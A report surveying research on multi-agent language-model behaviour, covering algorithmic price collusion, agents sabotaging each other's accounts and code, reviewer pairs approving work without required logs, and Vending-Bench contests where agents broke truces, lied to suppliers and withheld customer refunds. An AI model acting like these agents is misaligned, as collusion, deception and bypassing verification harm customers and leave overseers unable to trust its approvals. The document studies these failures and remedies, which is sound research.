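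Telling agents to be less patient doesn't always lower prices. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to tell agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. The researchers did not specify how much better earlier profit was, so even a very patient seller could have followed the instruction. A fixed time horizon is less ambiguous.

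### Models from four developers in one market

Competing firms may also buy their pricing software from different developers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers into a version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were small, inexpensive and from four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning off or set to the minimum. All received a shortened form of the profit prompt. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds for eight of the 11 combinations.

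| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
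| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

GPT's index was negative because its prices drifted far above the monopoly price in 14 of the 20 runs, and so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned little. On average, customers were worse off than under a monopoly. An authority that looked only at profits would have mistaken this for healthy competition.

The high prices that Gemini and Claude agents charged depended heavily on their opening prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They followed one another's price cuts for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing their prices. After that, a Gemini agent that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude agent 18 per cent. In four of the all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout, and each firm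 earned less than half of its competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

These prices seem to come more from agents opening with a high bid and being reluctant to change it than from a working system of threats. The agents' vocabulary is little help in deciding between these explanations, because DeepSeek agents colluded much less than Gemini or Claude agents but used words such as "collusion" more often, in 34 per cent of their notes.

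In mixed markets, a competitor gained more than the model that kept prices up. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek had a collusion index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini, because it took customers from Gemini, which seldom responded. Economists have long described this pattern among firms run by people, where the price leader bears the cost of the high price and its followers collect the profit. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they paired their two prompts. A regulator looking for the firm with the largest gain would often find one that had never raised its price.

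### Does diversity protect customers?

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that differences between sellers tend to break up collusion, and proposes that competition policy encourage varied algorithms. Lee finds that mixing models makes no significant difference on average. The collusion index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across uniform ones.

The papers disagree partly because they use different baselines. The first paper compares its mixed pairs with two patient agents, the most collusive pair of its kind. Lee compares each mixture with the average of the uniform markets it combines. By Lee's method, unequal patience would also have almost no effect, because the mixed pair reached 10 per cent and the average for the uniform pairs was 11 per cent (22 for two patient agents and 0 for two short-sighted ones). By the first paper's method, diversity would appear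 to clearly reduce collusion in Lee's mixture of Claude and DeepSeek, which had an index of 0.33, compared with 0.79 for the all-Claude market.

The papers also vary different things. An agent with a short horizon has less reason to collude, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices has trouble noticing a price cut. Lee's agents all had the same goal and information, and differed only in their underlying model. The closest equivalent in the other paper paired a larger model with a smaller one, and its result agrees with Lee's. The pair colluded about as well as two equal models, with the larger model as price leader.

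According to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also found that mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as uniform ones, in a different market with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Mixing models from different developers therefore seems to give little protection against collusion on its own. Lee's market with one seller of each kind was an exception, with prices close to the competitive level in half its runs. But this may be due to GPT rather than variety, because GPT kept prices moving in every market it joined, and Lee tested no four-seller market with three or four different models that left it out. Most of the effects of individual mixtures could also be due to chance, given the number of comparisons, and the small models Lee used will soon be out of date.

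### What the agents can see

How a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as which model it chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a more competitive market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms end up pricing close to cost in this market. Language-model agents kept prices high when they were set up as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, where they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round.

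Agents with a different setup competed prices down almost to cost. They received only a summary of their own results and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which a program drew their prices. The researchers tested these changes one at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. The form of the output made little difference. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the full history with a summary. With full histories and visible rival prices, at least 96 per cent of the agents' notes discussed the rival, but with summaries and hidden prices only 3 to 6 per cent did.

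This agrees with the 7 per cent lift for sellers with unequal data, and it suggests that hiding competitors' prices from pricing agents could be a practical remedy. That would be hard to enforce in an online shop, where anyone can read the prices.

Bichler and colleagues also found a reason for firms to adopt such agents even when they don't lead to high prices. Over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, the agents with summarised histories took 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit by undercutting opponents that were still experimenting. The advantage disappeared against algorithms that work out after each round what every other price would have earned. One of these priced just below a language-model agent with full histories, which was charging a high price, and took 71 per cent of the profit. A firm that relied on its rivals to keep prices up could lose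 profit to such a competitor.

### Sellers that share a model, and sellers that divide a market

Two firms that use the same language model may receive the same pricing advice without contacting each other. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *LLM Collusion*. They describe the language model by its tendency to recommend high prices, which changes as its developer retrains it, and its fidelity, which is how closely its answers follow that tendency. Below a critical level of fidelity, the market always becomes competitive in the long run. Above it, both competition and collusion are stable, and the model's initial tendency determines which one the market reaches. Making a model's answers more consistent, which most buyers would welcome, can therefore make collusion possible.

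The bidding game from the start of this report suggests why. If two firms receive independent advice, bidding low earns more, whatever the other firm does. If they always receive the same advice, they either both bid high and earn 3 or both bid low and earn 1, so they earn more when advised to bid high. Retraining that rewarded successful advice would then make advice to bid high more common. Whether this happens in practice depends on what data developers train on. Fish and colleagues ruled it out in their experiments because the developers did not train on the agents' queries.

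Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee summarises, had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents decide how much of two goods to produce, with each firm able to make one of them more cheaply. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival made at lower cost. This outcome is harder to judge than a high price because each good comes from the cheaper producer, which saves resources, but its buyers face a single seller.

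In all these experiments the agents could communicate only through their prices or quantities. When agents can message each other, as in the vending business simulation run by the company Andon Labs, they can also agree on prices explicitly.

### Remedies

Evidence is mixed on the simplest remedy, telling the agents not to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that agents built on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. In the experiments of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but a system that enforced the rules from outside did. Asking the model about its intentions is no safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered no and explained that price-fixing was illegal, but a merchant who relied on that answer in good faith could still end up with collusive prices.

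Garra compared three remedies in the two-seller market with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a financial penalty, which a simulated regulator subtracted from each seller's profit every round. The penalty was the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by the probability of detection, which the regulator estimated from how far prices were above the competitive level. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the rule. The third remedy was an additional seller that set random prices around the old competitive price.

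Garra measures collusion by price instead of profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The results for the profit prompt were as follows.

| Remedy | Average price | Position between competitive and monopoly price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty on overcharges | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
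| Additional seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning more than halved the excess over the competitive price, and the penalty nearly removed it. Adding a third seller brought prices below the new competitive level of about 1.38. Some of that drop came from ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers prices whether or not the other two had been colluding. An authority also can't easily create a new competitor in every market where it suspects a problem.

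The ranking of the three remedies is only suggestive, because the experiment used a single model and seven runs per condition. Garra's main significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with the unregulated market. The gap between the prompts was no longer significant with the warning or the penalty, but a considerable gap could go undetected with so few runs.

The penalty works even on an agent that knows nothing about the law and has no intention of colluding, because it makes high prices less profitable and the agent adjusts. But the regulator in the simulation knew the exact competitive and monopoly prices. A real authority would have to estimate them from the firms' costs and their customers' demand, and if its estimate of the competitive price were too low, it would punish sellers that were competing.

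## Experiments with agents that share a project or check each other's work

The pricing agents worked for rival firms, and their cooperation raised prices for customers. When several agents work on one piece of software, however, the people in charge usually want them to cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes how groups of agents behaved in such projects and in a few games, including a pricing game in which they colluded with and without private messages. Anthropic tested only its own Claude models, so the results may not hold for other developers' models. It also has a commercial interest in how its newest models compare with its older ones, although it reported plenty of unflattering behaviour.

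### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the conflict experiment, three copies of one model each had their own computer and access to a fourth machine, which ran the server side of an application written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite that program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at the start. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

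All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They closed each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Their methods became more aggressive as the dispute went on.

This is conflict in the sense defined earlier, because the agents damaged each other when they could have asked a human which language to use. All three were copies of the same model, so the clash came from their conflicting orders, not from differences in character, as Hammond and colleagues had warned could happen. The agents made it worse by mistaking the conflicting orders for hostility.

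Anthropic sorts the episodes into four outcomes: force, if one agent locked the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed on a settlement; and unsettled for the rest. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled.

The 98 per cent figure doesn't measure how peacefully the agents behaved, because the Mythos models often locked the others out first, and some episodes ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its victory. A firm would also want to know how often its agents sabotaged each other at all, and Anthropic reports that every model did.

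In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, left apologies and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language made the application run best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted the result and abandoned their orders. This ended the fight, but nobody with authority over the project had chosen the winning language.

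The experiment made conflict likely because it gave the agents incompatible orders and enough access to lock each other out. It can't show how often such conflicts happen in practice, though Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test.

### Building software in a group

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and a shared store of code. To change the shared code, an agent had to submit a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must merge into the main version. The researchers measured what share of these requests was merged and how much the agents worked on the same files.

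An agent's code-sharing score for a file is the fraction of the file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is the average across its files, weighted by the fraction of each file it wrote. For example, an agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which means it mostly worked alone.

The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, because the changes often clashed and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but only because each agent worked mostly in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

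A high merge rate can therefore mean that the agents coordinated well or that they avoided having to coordinate. It also doesn't measure the quality of the product. All the games were bad, even when Anthropic assigned roles or made one agent chief executive.

### The bug hunt

Searching for security flaws is easier to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects, gave them a forum, and had them review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21.

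The comparison is much less impressive after correcting for two differences. The group used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) as the independent agents. The independent agents had also been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's findings were outside it.

| Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
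| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Group, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Group, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

The advantage shrinks from nearly thirteenfold to about one and a half times. The last figure somewhat understates the group's efficiency, because the group spent some of its tokens on other code. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable within the core code.

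The two methods also had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed nine of the independent agents' 21 findings despite its larger budget. The group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to outperform uncoordinated searching in future. To test that, researchers would have to give the same agents the same code and budget with and without the forum.

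### When copies make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to act alike. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Identical names are harmless, but when agents share a limited resource, many of them making the same bad decision can cause a collapse.

In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. As in other social dilemmas, each agent had a reason to ask more often, but the system became nearly useless once they all did.

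Similarity could also help agents cooperate, since agents that always make the same choice can't gain by defecting alone. Yet when Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which lowered everyone's rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, so the result shows only that copies don't reliably use their similarity to cooperate.

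### Facts that never reach the group

Agents with the same goal can still fail if they don't tell each other what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. The other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they shared and weighed information poorly, not because they couldn't judge the options.

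More trust between agents would not solve this on its own, because an agent that believed every lone dissenter would do better in the first test but worse in a related one, where one of the agent's four informants sometimes lied. In that test, Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time even when the lies were frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

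*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines similar failures in 15 scenarios. In one, seven agents judged a false news story by its popularity, and three others checked it against specialist sources. The agent that summarised their views declared the story true in six of ten runs.

In another scenario, a medical pipeline, one agent proposed the correct treatment and a biased "senior clinician" proposed a wrong one. The last two agents in the pipeline chose correctly in all ten runs. When the researchers added a line to these two agents' prompts saying the clinician was highly experienced, both chose the wrong treatment in all ten runs, even though the prompts also said that authorities can be wrong. This is much stronger evidence than the news scenario because only the description of the clinician changed.

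### Other ways for a group to fail

Agents in a pipeline may also stop asking for clarification. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with several other places. On its own, the model asked what the user meant, but in a chain of agents that planned and booked the trip, it picked a city and went ahead. The chains never asked in any of the three runs of each of the four requests.

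Some of the failures came from the agents' incentives. When three agents had to divide up three steps of a project and two of the steps offered little reward, each waited for the others to take those steps, and all three runs failed. In another scenario, one agent could see a map and had to describe it to a partner, and was supposed to put the team's score ahead of its own. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false, and many of these left the more valuable squares for itself. Huang and colleagues call this strategic, but they didn't test a case where the agent gained nothing by lying, so some of the false reports may have been mistakes.

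An alliance also formed between two of three agents that were waiting for cheap computing time. An agent that had finished a job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. The first in line often did this for the third, but never for the second. When the favour was free, the first and third tended to use up the cheap hours, leaving none for the second. The agents wrote about building an alliance, but the third agent was the only one a favour could help, because the second was already next in line.

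Most conditions had between three and ten runs. In the group's pricing scenario, for example, the researchers counted collusion in one of five runs with the basic prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents also had a patient personality. With so few runs, the results show that a failure can happen but give little indication of how often it does.

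Mediation, one of the easier remedies to apply, looked promising. Three agents with conflicting cultural rules had to plan a festival, and a fourth summarised their positions after every round. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three runs reached agreement. Without the proposals, only one run did, and not steadily. However, the fourth agent also scored the agreement, so it was in effect evaluating its own mediation.

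### Pairs that approve work without the evidence

Anyone who has one agent check another's work relies on the checker not to approve it too readily. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents did a small task, such as testing code or searching a database, then exchanged messages and decided whether to accept or reject each other's work.

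The rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had received its partner's complete work log. But each agent could send only about 1,000 characters per episode, while the logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to Rzeczpospolita's report *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject every time.

The reward favoured breaking the rule. Both agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the facts, whether or not the reviewer had seen the log. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). *PROVE*, a follow-up study by Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), found that one model's work was correct 87 per cent of the time, so accepting it would earn an average of 8.7 points and rejecting it 1.3. After most episodes in which an agent obeyed the rule,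 it received feedback that its verdict was wrong.

Agents broke the rule without being told to. Luo and colleagues report that, across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of the ten-episode runs. According to Rzeczpospolita, this happened in 66 per cent of all episodes and became a settled habit in 79 per cent of runs.

The newspaper also describes three routes to this result. Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work, as Gemini 3.7 Flash agents did in 90 per cent of cases. In other pairs, one agent took the risk and earned the reward, and its partner then followed, which was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5 per cent). In the third route, both agents reached the same decision without discussing it, as Claude Opus 4.6 agents did in 68 per cent of cases.

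The models differed widely. Luo and colleagues recalculated the rates for ten of the 50 task sequences from the published records.

| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
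| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86% |

Luo and colleagues argue that the temptation to break the rule grows with competence, because an agent that obeys it is told it was wrong more often when its partner makes fewer mistakes. The five most accurate models broke the rule more than most of the others. But every model in the table had far more to gain from accepting than from rejecting, so the incentive can hardly explain why Gemma broke the rule at a sixth of Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate.

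### After the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether the behaviour ends when the reward does, as one would expect if the reward produced it. The experiment used 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, then continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

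| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

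The penalty was 10 points, so accepting could never earn more than rejecting, even with a partner that was always right. Most pairs still carried on, although they had only four episodes to learn from the penalty.

After one agent in a pair was replaced and the reward was switched off, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. With the reward on, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work too. Joint acceptance became established within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of newcomers. The experienced agents had learned that a summary is good enough, and this carried over to new partners, whereas the Q-learning sellers' collusion depended on a particular rival.

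Cahyono selected pairs that had already started to break the rule, so the rates may be higher than among pairs in general. The task also matters. In a small trial with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes once they knew the reward had stopped.

### Collusion or a badly designed rule?

The pairs broke the rule on evidence, although their instructions told them to maximise their reward while complying with it. By the definition used here, agents that cooperate in breaking their rules are colluding.

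It is less clear that they were cooperating. A seller in a cartel has to give up the profit from undercutting the others. In this game, each agent earns more by accepting whatever its partner does, so it needs no agreement and has no reason to break one. "Collusion" describes the pairs that made open deals reasonably well. Two agents that silently reached the same conclusion look more like two employees who have each stopped filling in a form that is impossible to complete. Only 9 of Cahyono's 45 pairs began with an open agreement.

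The designers had also given the agents a rule that nobody could satisfy and feedback that contradicted it. Cahyono calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to this and regards only its persistence as a problem. Even the persistence may be innocent, because the agents had learned from the feedback that the work was usually correct, and it still was after the reward stopped. When he told the agents that complete logs could now get through and planted faulty work, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

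The agents also seemed to have limits on what they would do for points. According to Rzeczpospolita, joint acceptance among Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72 per cent to zero when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of correct verdicts. In an exploratory test by Cahyono, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if an agent honestly said "no". The agents did not lie in any of their 60 answers, although they had just accepted most of the work without the complete log.

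The strongest reason to take the behaviour seriously is that the agents accepted most of the faulty work. Luo and colleagues report results for 200 verdicts by untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents that could not send complete logs. Their percentages imply that the agents accepted 124 of 174 correct pieces of work and 21 of 26 faulty ones. About 86 per cent of the accepted work was correct, compared with 87 per cent of all the work. The agents weren't using the summaries to tell good work from bad. The rule was badly designed, but the agents' way around it removed the check, so their approval gave no protection against faulty work.

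### Training agents to follow the rule

Luo and colleagues tried to train Qwen3.6-27B out of this behaviour. Simply penalising the acceptance of faulty work would be hard to get right, because the penalty needed depends on how often the partner is right. If a correct acceptance earns 1 point and the partner is right 87 per cent of the time, the penalty for a faulty acceptance must exceed 12 points before rejecting scores better. If the partner is right 95 per cent of the time, the penalty must exceed 37 points.

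The researchers therefore based the reward on the evidence instead of the outcome. During training, an agent that had received the complete log earned 1 point for a right verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it lost 1 point for accepting the work and got nothing for rejecting it, whether or not the work was correct. The training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. After four rounds of training, agents solved 86.7 per cent of their tasks with this second reward and 80.8 per cent without it.

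After 192 training runs of six episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. The agents' success at their own tasks hardly changed. They kept their memories and received the same discouraging feedback, but they less often wrote notes to themselves that loosened the rule, and seldom acted on the ones they did write. The effect persisted when the rule was reworded. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69 per cent.

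When complete logs could get through, the trained agents accepted 92 per cent of the work that came with one, the same share as the untrained agents, so training had not simply taught them to reject everything. But a third of their verdicts in that setting accepted work whose log was missing or failed the researchers' exact check. In many of these cases, the log was nearly complete or in a slightly different format.

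When logs could not get through, the trained agents followed the rule and accepted only 1 faulty piece of work instead of 21, but they also accepted only about 10 correct ones instead of 124. Training can make agents follow a bad rule, and users then suffer its full effects. If the problem is that evidence can't get through, repairing the channel removes the cause. In Cahyono's test, this immediately stopped nearly all acceptance of faulty work, though he gives no figures for correct work.

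Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards built into individual agents cannot prevent group failures on their own. The conference version of their paper, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, calls for safety design at the level of the mechanism instead. In the checking game, training the agents nearly eliminated one such failure, but this also depended on a mechanism, because a program outside the agents' control had to confirm that the log had arrived. Luo and colleagues trained one model on one rule, and they note that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. For example, a program can confirm that code has passed its tests, but not that a reviewer has understood it.

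## Long simulations of rival businesses, towns and states

Some behaviour appears only after agents have dealt with each other for a while. In the checking game, pairs needed several episodes to form a habit, which they kept after the reward ended. Other researchers let agents run a business for a simulated year or live in a simulated town for two weeks. These agents had money, memories and ways to write to each other.

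*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary tests to exams because they set one task in a tidy setting and end within hours. It argues that a small bias in how an agent takes risks can grow over weeks, because the agent keeps acting on its own memories and on other agents' reactions. A long simulation also gives agents more ways to pursue their goals. A seller in a laboratory pricing experiment can only set a price, but a seller with email in a year-long simulation can also lie to its suppliers, break a truce or start a second business.

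But researchers lose much of their control in long simulations. Fish and colleagues, for example, could rewind a pricing agent and change its notes. In a simulated year, an early quarrel can affect everything that follows, so a run with hundreds of thefts is closer to one observation than to hundreds. Long runs are also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulating one year of a vending machine business takes many millions of tokens, and each model's published score averages only five runs.

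### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench 2 comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. A single agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete at the same task.

In July 2026 Andon Labs published the results of a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Each ran its own machine on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco, according to the news site Dagens. The agents could email each other under human names and write to a "management" contact, who never intervened.

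All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, according to Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch's report. Sol promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin made it the cheapest seller on the street, which is the same temptation to undercut as in the market model described earlier. Opus 5 then lowered its price too.

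The aim of the contest made such agreements fragile. That aim was to make more money than the other models, according to TechCrunch's article, excerpted in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI admits Hugging Face hack was much bigger than previously known*. In the bidding game from the start of this report, the firms finish level if both bid high or both bid low, while a firm that bids low alone finishes 5 points ahead. A firm that cared only about its lead would therefore always bid low, however long the game lasted. With three sellers, two can still gain by joining forces against the third, but a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally does not help a seller that only wants to win. Fish and colleagues instead told their agents to maximise their own firm's profit, which a cartel increases. The broken truces in the Arena are therefore poor evidence that agents with an ordinary profit target would fail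 to keep a cartel going.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all runs, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts leave out how many agreements each model made, so they don't show how reliable each was. But some of Opus 5's breaches were clearly deliberate. Its written reasoning included plans to offer truces and immediately break them to drain its rivals' cash, Dagens reports. After dropping one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about the change for a week while both of Kimi's competitors undercut it, according to the Japanese aggregator TechFeed.

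TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so Opus 5 did not win by breaking the most agreements. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the version without competitors, and Dagens wrongly cites that figure in declaring it the winner.

Opus 5 also went into wholesaling without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It told suppliers about cheaper offers that did not exist. It ignored customers who were owed refunds, and paid out only $8.54 across six Arena runs. TechRepublic reports that at one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed price floors and a division of products between the sellers anyway. Merely informing it of the law might therefore have achieved little.

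### How training changed the sellers

Earlier Claude models had behaved in similar ways. Tangermann reported in Futurism in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena, and Andon Labs found deception and power-seeking in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often, and that Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in it. It also did worse at running its business.

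In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic attributed the lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. Anderson summarises this explanation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs still found cartels, so Anderson overstates the change in writing that the behaviour disappeared. According to a post listed by Backlist, the Opus 4.8 system card gives the model's weak resistance to hostile agents as one reason for its poorer results.

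This suggests that training an agent not to be exploited also makes it more willing to exploit others. The evidence is limited, because successive models differ in many ways and Anthropic's explanation doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. Other developers' models may also respond differently. Anderson found almost no other multi-agent tests in system cards to compare with this one.

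The improvement did not last. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. However, when Fable 5 competed directly against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start any collusion, and it also planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer.

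A few days before the July contest, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, as TechFeed notes. This is compatible with the contest result, because Anthropic tested the model in standard audit scenarios, and a model can behave well on average in those but badly when competing for money against rivals it can deceive.

### A town for each model

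Emergence World, built by the company Emergence AI, simulates a town. Ten agents share more than 40 places, including a library and a police station, and have roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. They have over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Proposals pass with 70 per cent of the vote and can change the rules, distribute resources or permanently remove an agent. Agents must also keep earning energy, and they die if they run out.

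The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the designers gave the agents tools to punch other agents, steal from them and burn down buildings. Akkil and colleagues count every successful use of these tools as a crime. They ran five copies of the town for up to 15 days, changing only the models. The crime figures in the table are from Fortune (2026), except those for the mixed town, which are from the blog alphai.cz (2026).

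| Agents in the town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | none after four days | few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | none after seven days | no votes |
| All four models | 352 | 3 of 10 | most votes, close to deadlock |

Gemini's and Grok's towns both had about 46 crimes a day. Gemini's total was almost four times as high because Grok's agents were all dead within four days. Most of the crimes in Gemini's town were physical attacks (507), and another 111 were arson, according to Verdict. All ten Gemini agents still survived, so survival is a poor measure of how peaceful a town was. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed each other but died because they failed to coordinate.

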